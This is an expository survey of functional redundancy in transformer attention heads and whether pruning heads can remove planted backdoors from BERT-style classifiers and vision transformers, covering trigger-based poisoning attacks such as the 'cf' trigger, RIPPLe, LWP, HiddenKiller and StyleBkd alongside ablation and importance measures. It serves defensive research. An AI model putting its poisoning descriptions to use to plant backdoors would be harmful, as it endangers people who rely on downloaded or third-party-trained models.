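# Functional redundancy in transformers and the removal of backdoors by pruning

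## Attention heads, backdoors and the idea of pruning one to remove the other

A transformer is a type of neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each word or fragment of an image, and revises those vectors layer by layer. Most language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Each layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that carry information from one position in the sequence to another. After training, many of these heads are dispensable. An early study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), found that a few specialised heads contributed most to the model's performance and that the rest could be pruned. Functional redundancy means that a model keeps doing what it did after losing some of its components, because those components contributed little or because others do the same work.

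A backdoor, or Trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The model performs normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. One proposed remedy is head pruning, the permanent removal of attention heads. Redundancy makes this attractive because, if a model can lose many of its heads and still perform well, it may also be able to lose the ones that carry the backdoor.

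### How a transformer layer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for translation. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the text. The dot product is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. A function named softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output for the token is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

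softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. Training depends on the division by √d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size. Softmax applied to scores that far apart puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients the model learns from become tiny. Dividing by √d brings the typical score back to around 1.

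The attention weights matter most for backdoors. According to *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), they govern how important every other token is in computing the current token's next representation. If a head gives the word "dull" a weight of 0.9, nine tenths of the mixture it passes on comes from "dull".

Each layer has several heads, each with its own matrices, so they can weight the same text differently. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and described joining their results end to end, then multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is equivalent to cutting the output matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. A layer's attention output is therefore a sum with one term per head. Ablating a head, which means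 switching it off to see what changes, deletes its term and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged.

A feed-forward block follows attention and consists of two linear maps with a simple non-linear function between them. The model applies it to each position separately, so it can transform what a token's vector already contains, but only the attention heads can bring in information from other tokens.

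The attention step and the feed-forward block each add their output to their input instead of replacing it. With this residual connection, a vector x becomes x + f(x), where f is either of the two. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and every component reads its input from it and adds its output back. A transformer can therefore lose a head and still function, because the sum is missing only that head's contribution and later layers still receive the rest.

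Treating the heads' outputs as a plain sum is a slight simplification, because transformers also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their account. With normalisation, deleting one head also changes the scale of what remains, so later layers receive a different input and may respond differently.

### BERT and the vision transformer

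BERT applies this design to understanding text. Its vocabulary holds 30,000 word pieces, and its developers first trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them (*BERT*, 2018). To build a classifier, users add a single output layer and continue training all the weights on labelled examples. This fine-tuning takes one to a few hours on one chip, which is why so many people start from a model that someone else has trained.

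BERT classifies a text using a single vector that represents the whole text. This is the final vector of [CLS], an extra token that starts every input, and the output layer receives no other vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an account of fast classifiers, describes this as a weakness because other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that the [CLS] vector loses.

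Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer design to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a word. A 224 by 224 pixel image, cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches, becomes a sequence of 196 patches. As in BERT, a class token goes at the front of the sequence, and its final state feeds the classifier.

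The vision transformer also uses BERT's sizes. The base versions of both models have 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and vectors of length 768; BERT has 110 million parameters and the vision transformer 86 million. The number of heads therefore doesn't explain any difference in how the two respond to losing heads. The models still differ in other ways. The vision transformer normalises before each block, while BERT normalises after it, and the vision transformer was trained on labelled pictures, while BERT was trained on raw text.

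From the sizes above, one head in BERT-base has about 197,000 weights, less than 0.2 percent of the model's total. All 144 heads together hold roughly a quarter. Head pruning cannot change the feed-forward blocks, which hold about half of the weights, or the table of word-piece vectors, which holds most of the rest.

Research on text backdoors still relies on BERT, although it is an old model. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) tested their defence on BERT-base, the smaller DistilBERT and three language models of about seven billion parameters.

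### A classifier that obeys the letters "cf"

Suppose a company uses BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model does this well, except that it classifies any review containing the meaningless string "cf" as positive. That string is the trigger, and "positive" is the target class. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) produced this behaviour in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. One of their test sentences complains that it takes talent to make such a lifeless movie about such a heinous man. The model gave this sentence a 0.10 percent probability of being positive, which rose to 100 percent when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless".

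Image models can also have backdoors, and the trigger is usually a small pattern in one part of the picture. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* that pasting a square of 30 by 30 pixels onto pictures was enough to make a vision transformer put many of them in a class the attacker chose.

Five attacks on text models recur in the research on pruning:

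- BadNets, which began as an attack on image classifiers, uses rare words such as "cf" as triggers and works through poisoned training data alone.
- RIPPLe, the method of Kurita and colleagues, also uses rare words but aims to keep the backdoor alive through later fine-tuning.
- LWP, from *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), uses rare words and anchors the backdoor in all the hidden layers, again for durability.
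- HiddenKiller uses an unusual sentence structure, with a subordinate clause at the front, and needs no particular word.
- StyleBkd uses a writing style, for instance that of the Bible.

The last two are much harder to spot by reading, since the triggered text is ordinary grammatical English.

### What the defender has to work with

Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, describe the usual situation, in which someone downloads a pre-trained model from a public site such as Hugging Face and fine-tunes it on clean, private data. The user does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger might be, which class the attacker wanted or how the attacker trained the model, and has no copy of the model that is guaranteed to be safe. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) notes that the same problem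 arises when a company pays a third party to do its training.

Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove the backdoor. The trigger string "cf" rarely occurs in real reviews, so further training on them provides little signal to change the model's response to it.

Some defences need more than the suspect model and clean text. One kind combines the suspect model's weights with those of a model known to be clean. The 2026 method of Chapagain and colleagues needs examples that contain the trigger, so the defender has to either know the trigger or reconstruct it with another technique. These methods may be good, but they solve an easier problem. Pruning is attractive because it might work without these extra resources.

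### Clean accuracy, attack success and flipped labels

Researchers who study defences plant the backdoors themselves, so they can measure things that a real defender cannot. Three numbers matter, and an invented example shows how they relate.

Take 1,000 reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and a backdoored model that classifies 920 of them correctly, 460 of each kind. Its clean accuracy is 92 percent. Now put "cf" into the 500 negative reviews. If 495 of them come out positive, the label flip rate (LFR) is 495/500, or 99 percent:

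LFR = (triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model puts in the target class) / (all triggered inputs from outside the target class)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the output the attacker wants. When all of those inputs come from classes other than the attacker's target, as in the definition in *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), ASR and LFR are the same number. They can differ if the trigger is also put into positive reviews. Suppose a defence removes the backdoor completely, so that "cf" no longer has any effect. The model still misclassifies 40 of the 500 negative reviews as positive, as it always did, and correctly classifies 460 of the 500 positive ones. The LFR is 8 percent, but an ASR counted over all 1,000 reviews would be 50 percent, which would wrongly suggest that the attack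 still works half the time.

A defender cannot rely on clean accuracy to reveal a backdoor. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, Kurita and colleagues measured 92.9 percent accuracy for an unpoisoned BERT model. When the attacker knew the fine-tuning data, their backdoored models scored between 91.5 and 93.1 percent, so one of them was more accurate than the unpoisoned model. The label flip rate rose from 4.2 to 100 percent. For the base vision transformer, Subramanya and colleagues found that BadNets lowered accuracy only from 79.09 to 78.79 percent while raising the attack success rate from 0 to 69.6 percent.

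The unpoisoned BERT's LFR was not zero because it misclassified some negative reviews, and those mistakes count as flips. This baseline flip rate is small for rare words but can be very large for attacks that rewrite the sentence. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave rewritten SST-2 sentences to BERT models trained only on clean data. The models assigned about 25 percent of the sentences with altered structure to the attacker's class, and between 79 and 85 percent of those with altered style. Some of the rewritten sentences were strange, and in others the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the attacker's class was now the correct label.

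A defence against HiddenKiller or StyleBkd can therefore lower the LFR only so far, and an LFR of 25 percent may mean that nothing is left to remove. This limit also varies with the set-up, so only a baseline from the same test set is useful. Zhao and colleagues measured an LFR of about 35 percent for a BERT model with a StyleBkd backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning, less than half of what Shen and colleagues found with no backdoor.

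### The idea and its two assumptions

The transformer's structure gives a reason to look for a backdoor in the attention heads. The classifier receives only the final [CLS] vector, the trigger sits elsewhere in the input, and only heads move information between positions. A trigger such as "cf" can therefore affect the classification only through at least one head. Consistent with this, *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) reports that some heads of backdoored models shifted their attention to the trigger when it was present.

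Many heads are dispensable by one measure of redundancy or another, and a backdoor sits in a few heads, so pruning those few should remove the backdoor while preserving accuracy. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six versions of this idea for a defender who has neither the trigger nor a clean reference model.

The argument assumes that the backdoor is concentrated in a few heads. The structural point above guarantees that some head carries the trigger's influence, but not that only a few do. If thirty heads can each bring enough of "cf" to the [CLS] position, pruning five of them will not remove the backdoor. The trigger may also act in stages, first altering the vectors of neighbouring words, which other heads then pass on. Part of the backdoor may also be in the feed-forward blocks or the word-piece vectors, which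 head pruning does not change. An attack like LWP, which targets every layer, makes concentration look doubtful.

Pruning also assumes that the clean task does not need the heads that carry the backdoor. General redundancy does not establish this, because a model may be able to lose 50 of its 144 heads without harm while the backdoor heads are among the other 94. For example, a head in a sentiment classifier might bring the most telling word of a review to the [CLS] position. That word would be "dull" in an ordinary review and the trigger "cf" in an attacker's input. Cutting the head would weaken both the attack and the classifier.

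Only experiments can show whether the two sets of heads overlap, and the answer may depend on the kind of model. When Lyu and colleagues switched off the heads that the trigger had captured, their vision transformers kept almost all of their clean accuracy, but their BERT models lost some of theirs.

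## Ways of measuring redundancy

Pruning can remove a backdoor with little loss of performance only if the heads that carry it are redundant, and no single test shows whether a head is redundant. Researchers disable heads and measure how much performance drops, estimate that drop from gradients, compare heads' attention patterns, or test whether one head can replace another. The results often disagree, partly because "redundant" covers several situations.

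### Removing one head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head a mask variable ξ that multiplies its output. A layer's attention output then becomes

Σₕ ξₕ Attₕ(x)

where Attₕ(x) is the term that head h contributes for input x. With every ξ at 1, the model works as usual. Setting one ξ to 0 ablates that head, and its importance is the resulting fall in accuracy, or rise in loss, over a test set. For BERT-base this takes 144 runs through the test set, one per head, and most heads turn out to be dispensable when removed singly.

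Zeroing an attention head is easy to get wrong in code. A layer's output matrix mixes the heads' results, so zeroing one head's share of the numbers after that step deletes part of the mixture instead of the head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports this mistake in existing software and measures its effect on the language model GPT-2 small. Across the model's 144 heads, the faulty and correct results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

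Accuracy is also a coarse measure of damage. GPT-2 small completed a repeated sequence of four words correctly 99.5 percent of the time and never got simple additions exactly right. Its accuracy on additions could not fall further, and its accuracy on sequences would fall only when the right answer was no longer the model's top choice. Removing a head could cut the model's confidence in the right answer from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing accuracy. Huang therefore recorded the log-probability of the right answer, which changes with any loss of confidence. Clean accuracy has the same weakness in backdoor research, since a pruned classifier can keep its score while becoming much less sure of its answers.

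Huang also tested whether the important heads mattered specifically for copying. The five heads whose removal did the most damage on half of the copying examples lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 on the other half when removed, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. The effect was therefore real, but it was not clearly larger for copying than for addition, and a modest difference in the main experiment shrank in a larger one. Removing these heads may disrupt almost everything the model does. A supposed backdoor head needs the same check, since removing it should hurt the attack far more than ordinary classification.

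### What to put in the head's place

Deleting a head is equivalent to replacing its output with zeros, which is called zero ablation. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. None of the three replacements contains any information about the current input, yet they can damage the model by very different amounts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by treating a head's output as the sum of its average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation also removes the average.

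Zeroing a head can make a model fail even when the head's output contains almost no information. If a head adds nearly the same vector for every input, the later layers adapt during training to a residual stream that always includes that vector. Zeroing the head then gives them an input unlike any they were trained on. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the head carried. Resampling can cause spoofing too. If a head's output on a positive review replaces its output on a negative one, a sentiment classifier receives misleading evidence as well as losing the correct evidence.

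To separate the harm caused by lost information from the harm caused by spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. Any extra damage from another replacement must be spoofing, because the optimal constant also carries no information about the input. They compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2 small had to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, which could be a head or a feed-forward block, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing, 33.0 percent as much as the mean and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. By this estimate, about 89 percent of the harm from zeroing a typical component did not come from lost information.

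The gap between zeros and means is not always so large. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance by 40.6 percent with zeros and 36.3 percent with means. Because these heads were important, most of the harm probably came from losing them, whichever replacement was used. The extra harm that zeros cause matters more for heads near the bottom of the ranking, which are the ones a pruner wants to identify. This fits a finding in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) that a reduced model had to keep more components when zeros replaced the rest than when means did.

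Zero ablation is still well justified for pruning, because a pruned head contributes zero. It correctly predicts the immediate damage even where it overstates how much information the head supplied. A defender can avoid some of that damage by adding the head's average output, which is a constant vector, to the layer's bias before removing the head. This requires no extra computation when the model runs, because the bias is a fixed vector that the layer already adds.

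### Removing several heads together

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative when a score reaches 1, and two heads each add 2 to that score. Removing one head lowers the score from 4 to 2, which leaves the label unchanged, but removing both lowers it to 0 and flips the label. Testing one head at a time would therefore mark both as dispensable, and a defender who pruned both would break the classifier.

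The choice of metric is part of the problem here. Each removal lowers the score by 2, so someone who recorded the score instead of the label would have noticed both losses. A simple formula shows the difference. If Δ(A) is the damage from removing head A and Δ(A, B) the damage from removing both, the interaction between them is

I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

The interaction between heads A and B is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. It is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 when measured by the change in score, but 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when measured by the number of flipped labels. If B increases its output whenever A is missing, however, even the score hardly changes after A's removal, and only removing both heads shows that the model depended on the pair.

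Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found that removing certain components together from small transformers trained to sort numbers reduced accuracy far more than removing one alone. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward block, for 20 components in all. Ye looked at components that ranked high on a gradient score even though removing any one of them had little effect. Over ten training runs, removing one such component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

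Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average single loss, when the fair comparison is with the sum of the single losses. Ye does not state how many heads were removed at once, but the runs had about 3.5 such heads each, so the single losses would add up to roughly 11 points. By that estimate, the joint damage was about four times the expected amount, which is still a large interaction. The interaction also varied a great deal between runs. In one run, the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14. In another, removing the heads one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, and removing them together cut it from 73 percent to zero.

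These were tiny models on an artificial task, and Ye tested them on longer sequences than they had trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in BERT. But they show that removals that are harmless individually can be disastrous when made together.

Testing every combination of heads is impossible in a model of normal size. BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 481 million sets of five. Michel and colleagues gave this as their reason for removing heads in order of a score that takes little compute, instead of searching for the best set.

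### Estimating importance from gradients

The score that Michel and colleagues used is the sensitivity of the loss to each mask variable:

Iₕ = E |∂L(x)/∂ξₕ|

L(x) is the model's loss on input x, and E is the average over the data. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as ξₕ moves away from 1. If the loss kept changing at that rate until ξₕ = 0, deleting the head would change the loss by the derivative with its sign reversed. The score is therefore a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of ablating the head, and many papers call it Taylor importance. The absolute value prevents inputs where the head helps from cancelling inputs where it hurts in the average.

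By the chain rule, the same quantity can be written as

Iₕ = E |Attₕ(x)ᵀ ∂L(x)/∂Attₕ(x)|

A head therefore scores low if its output is small, if the loss is insensitive to that output, or if the output points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. The main advantage of this method is speed, since one forward and one backward pass over the data gives the scores of all the heads at once. Michel and colleagues also found that removing heads in this order worked better than ordering them by their single-ablation results.

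The approximation fails where the loss curves sharply. In the classifier with two heads, the score is 3 above the threshold. The usual loss for such a classifier is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the score minus the threshold. The gradient predicts that deleting one head will raise this loss by 0.09 and deleting both will raise it by 0.19, but the true increases are 0.26 and 1.26. The model is so confident that a small change in either head hardly affects the loss, and the gradient at that point does not reflect how much more steeply the loss rises as the score falls. The approximation also adds up the damage from each head separately, so it cannot capture interactions between heads.

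Ye measured how well gradients predicted the effect of ablating a single head, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.72 for models trained to reverse a sequence but only 0.27 for the sorting models, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 between runs. Ye scored each head by the size of the gradient on its weights, which is cruder than the mask derivative. This score also tended to overrate early layers, where gradients were up to three times as large as in the last layer. Michel and colleagues rescaled their scores within each layer, which would remove some of that error.

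Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, compared Taylor importance with the best possible choice of heads. They studied only the last layer of a base-size vision transformer, where there are just 220 ways to keep three of the 12 heads. This made it feasible to try every way of keeping three, six or nine heads for each of 448 images. They scored each choice by its KL divergence from the full model, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. With three heads left, the best choices had an average divergence of 0.081, compared with 0.212 for heads picked by Taylor importance.

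Accuracy differed much less. The full model classified 81.9 percent of the images correctly, compared with 81.5 percent for the best choices and 80.6 percent for the Taylor choices. Finding the best choice requires running the full model and all the alternatives, so it is an upper bound and not a pruning method. A gradient score may be good enough if the goal is only to preserve clean accuracy, even if it picks a poor set of heads for preserving the model's detailed behaviour.

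Any score of this kind also depends on the data used to compute it. A defender who has only clean text can estimate which heads matter for the clean task, but not which heads matter when a trigger is present.

### Similar attention maps

One can also look for heads that resemble each other, instead of measuring damage. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared all 144 heads of BERT-base. For a sentence of n tokens, each head produces an attention map, an n by n table in which each row holds the weights that one token gives to all the tokens. For every pair of heads, the paper computed the distance between corresponding rows of their maps, then averaged it over the rows and over as many as 1,000 sentences. The result was a 144 by 144 table in which a small number meant that two heads attended to much the same tokens.

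One of their distances was the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of weights p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights that never fall on the same token. Two heads that split their attention between the same two tokens, one 90 to 10 and the other 10 to 90, are 0.73 apart. Three more distances of the same type compared the attention maps row by row. Another three compared whole maps, so they also reflected statistical relationships between rows.

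In the table, heads in the same layer or in neighbouring layers were more alike than heads far apart, and the row-by-row distances grouped the layers into the first four, the middle six and the last two. Fine-tuning hardly changed this pattern. Fine-tuning on one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, changed the entries by an average of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern was similar across eight language tasks, and it persisted when Bian and colleagues fed BERT random sequences of tokens.

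That last result is surprising, since random tokens have no grammar or meaning for the heads to process, and it is a reason to interpret the clusters cautiously. Bian and colleagues suggest that the special tokens are responsible, because many heads put most of their attention weight on [CLS] or on [SEP], the marker that ends each sentence, whatever else the input contains. If so, the distances partly reflect this default behaviour and may be a poor guide to what the heads do on real text.

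They nevertheless built a pruning method on the clusters:

1. Run random tokens through the pre-trained model and compute the table of distances.
2. Group the heads into as many clusters as there are heads to keep.
3. Keep the most representative head of each cluster and remove the others.
4. Fine-tune what is left on the task.

On four of the eight tasks, including SST-2, the method could remove 85 percent of the heads, leaving 22, with a performance loss below 5 percent. On two more, it could remove 75 percent. The other two tasks did not fit this pattern, possibly because their test sets were small.

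These figures are much higher than they would be for a finished classifier, because the model was fine-tuned after pruning and the remaining weights could adapt. It is also unclear how much the clustering contributed, because Bian and colleagues did not compare their method with others. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues found in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* that removing even large numbers of randomly chosen heads had limited effect on accuracy. A pruning method's success is therefore evidence for the measure it uses only if the method outperforms random choice.

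Attention maps also don't record what information a head takes from the tokens and adds to the residual stream. If two heads have identical maps, one could still pass on a word's sentiment while the other passes on its grammatical number. Heads with different maps could also support the same classification by drawing on different words in the review.

### Similar representations

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the vectors that components produce. Run n inputs through a model, put the vectors from one component in the rows of a matrix X and those from another in the rows of Y, and subtract the average from every column. The linear version of CKA is then

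CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent description is easier to picture. The product XXᵀ is an n by n table of how similar each pair of inputs looks to the first component, and YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between those two tables. It is 1 if both components arrange the inputs in the same way and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors or enlarging them by a constant factor makes no difference, which is useful because two components may store the same information along different axes.

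Researchers mostly apply CKA to whole layers. If the vectors before and after a series of layers are very similar, removing those layers seems safe. Kim and Lim (2026) tested that inference in *Functional Depth Is Learned* by removing two, three or four consecutive layers from seven language models and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The inference held reasonably well in six of the models, with rank correlations between CKA and damage from −0.44 to −0.81.

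In the seventh model, Amber-7B, CKA was useless as a guide. Removing the two layers ranked safest by CKA raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the two ranked riskiest raised it only to 26.9. Removing the layers ranked safest also did more harm when three or four layers were removed. Residual connections carry each layer's input forward, so the vectors before and after a layer can be very similar even if the small difference between them is essential.

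A related test by Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, used a language model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. They zeroed two streams, restored one of them, and computed how much of the damage this repaired:

Recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both removed)

Damage here is measured as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. For two streams with fairly similar representations, restoring one repaired 82 percent of the damage, while restoring the other repaired only 67 percent. Similarity is the same in both directions, so no similarity score could have shown which stream mattered more.

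### Whether another head can take over

Chen and colleagues turned this idea of rescue into a measure of redundancy between heads, called conditional functional substitutability. For a given input, remove head i and record D(i), the divergence of the model's predictions from those of the full model. Then multiply the output of another head j in the same layer by a number α, and choose the α that brings the predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The substitutability of i by j is the share of the damage that this repairs:

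S(i → j) = 1 − (smallest divergence over α) / D(i)

If removing head i causes a divergence of 0.010, and scaling head j to 1.6 times its normal strength reduces that divergence to 0.004, then S is 0.6. The measure is asymmetric because j may be able to compensate for i even when i cannot compensate for j. It is also specific to an input and depends on the final predictions, not on the heads' internals.

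The cheaper measures are poor guides to it. On 12 images, Chen and colleagues took heads from every layer of a vision transformer, ranked five candidate substitutes for each by substitutability, and compared the ranking with what other measures gave. The average rank correlations were:

| Measure | Rank correlation with substitutability |
|---|---|
| Taylor importance | 0.239 |
| Similarity of attention maps | 0.018 |
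| Similarity in direction of the heads' outputs | 0.009 |
| Similarity of the heads' weights | −0.005 |
| Size of the heads' outputs | −0.013 |

The experiment tested whether a measure can be used to choose the right replacement for a given head, not whether it can be used to identify which heads are replaceable. The 0.24 for Taylor importance therefore means only that important heads tend to make slightly better substitutes. The sample of twelve images is also very small. Still, the near-zero figure for attention maps is a serious problem for pruning by similarity, because keeping one head from each cluster makes sense only if that head can replace the others.

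Permanent pruning faces a further difficulty because the best substitute for a head changed from image to image. It was the same for two different images only 16.7 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for random picks among five candidates. When Chen and colleagues fixed one substitute per head and did not adjust its strength, it repaired only 0.15 percent of the damage. Choosing the best substitute and strength for each image raised this to 37 percent. High substitutability therefore means that the remaining heads could produce the missing effect under ideal control, which a pruned model lacks, although further training may teach it some of the adjustment.

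### Idle heads, duplicates and backups

Distinguishing three kinds of redundancy helps explain why these measures disagree. A head may do nothing. It may supply the same information as another head, so that either would be enough. Or it may do necessary work that other components take over when it is removed, which is called self-repair. The table shows what an experimenter would find in an ideal example of each kind, with two heads, A and B.

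| | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | B's effect while A is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both idle | none | none | none | none |
| Duplicates | none | none | large | same as A's |
| B is a backup for A | none | none | large | little or none |

Single ablation gives the same result in all three rows. Joint ablation identifies the idle pair, but telling duplicates from backups requires comparing what B does before and after A is removed.

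Idle heads are the easiest to find. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 12 ways of finding them in 14 language models and checked each by zeroing the heads it selected. On average, they could zero more than 12 percent of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the original. The most reliable sign was a small output compared with other heads in the same layer, and attention weights alone were less reliable. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token is often idle, because that token's value vector tends to be close to zero, but a head that spreads its attention over several tokens can also be idle if their value vectors are all tiny.

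Whether a head is idle depends on the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected heads separately for each question, and they cite earlier work showing that a head of Llama-2-7B could be inactive on Wikipedia text and active on computer code. A head that responds only to a backdoor's trigger would likewise look idle on all the clean data a defender has. Pruning heads that look idle could therefore remove the backdoor by chance, but it would leave the attack intact if those heads had nothing to do with the trigger.

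Backups are the hardest to find in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, while the main heads are working, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same output and gradient as an irrelevant head, and removing either can have no effect. No score computed from these quantities in the intact model can then tell them apart. To find the backups, researchers can remove the main heads first and then measure how much more damage removing each remaining head does. In GPT-2 small, removing three heads that help the model name the right person lowered its preference for that person's name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight documented backups compensated.

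Duplication and repair help a defender when they preserve performance on the clean task after pruning. But they can also preserve the backdoor, in which case removing the head that responds most strongly to the trigger may leave the attack success rate almost unchanged.

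## How much redundancy BERT-style models and vision transformers have

Published estimates of the share of attention heads that can be removed from a transformer range from 20 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of this variation comes from how the experiments were run rather than from the models. Only some researchers retrain the model after pruning. Some stop pruning at the first visible drop in accuracy, while others accept losing a tenth of the original accuracy. A figure such as "40 percent of heads" therefore means little without the model, the task, the accuracy lost and whether the model was retrained.

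These figures set a rough limit on how many heads a defender can remove. They also bear on whether backdoored vision transformers kept their accuracy in the experiment of Lyu and colleagues, while BERT models lost some, because vision transformers have more redundant heads.

### Pruning without retraining

Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models in order of their gradient scores, without retraining the models afterward. They could remove 40 percent of the heads (about 58 of 144) from BERT-base with no noticeable fall in accuracy after it had been fine-tuned for MNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An English-to-French translation model with 288 heads could lose only 20 percent. Beyond those points, both models' performance dropped sharply.

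The limit also varied between tasks. BERT could lose up to 60 percent of its heads on the film reviews of SST-2, and up to 50 percent on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same). In a later popular account, Michel gives "up to 60%" as the overall result, but that matches only SST-2. These limits are approximate, because the paper sets no threshold for a noticeable loss and the experiments removed heads 10 percent at a time.

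The same paper is also known for showing that a single layer of BERT can work with only one head. Michel and colleagues removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, accuracy rose by up to 0.10 percentage points or fell by up to 0.96, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Each test removed only 11 heads, less than 8 percent of the total, so the result doesn't show that all 12 layers could be cut to one head at once. That would remove 92 percent of the heads, far more than BERT could lose without retraining.

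Redundancy was also very uneven within the translation model. Its encoder, the half that processes the English source text, has 96 heads. Only eight of them significantly changed translation quality when removed individually, and four of those removals improved it. The decoder, the half that generates the translation, has layers of heads that take input from the encoder. Reducing the last of these layers to one head lowered the BLEU score from 36 to about 22. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The decoder gets information about the source sentence only through these heads, so they are hard to replace.

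Heads that were important on one test set also tended to be important on another from a different domain, with a correlation above 0.5. A defender who did not train the model should therefore be able to rank its heads usefully with their own clean text, even if that text differs somewhat from the original training data. Redundancy also develops during training. In a smaller translation model, all heads mattered about equally in the first two passes through the data. From the tenth pass onwards, the model could lose up to 40 percent of its heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of its score. A briefly trained model may therefore have fewer redundant heads than one of the same design trained for longer.

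### Pruning with retraining

Redundancy figures are much higher when the model keeps training during pruning. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, added a penalty for every gate that stayed open, and resumed training. The gates settled close to 0 or 1, so training determined which heads to remove. The encoder of their English-to-Russian model had 48 heads. On the WMT dataset, whose sentences average 24 tokens, removing 38 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which average 8 tokens, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25.

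The 44 removed heads were not necessarily idle, since the model partly relearned its task with the heads that remained. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder during pruning so that it could not compensate for the removed encoder heads, but the remaining encoder heads could still change. Some that had attended only to the neighbouring word began to follow grammatical relations as well.

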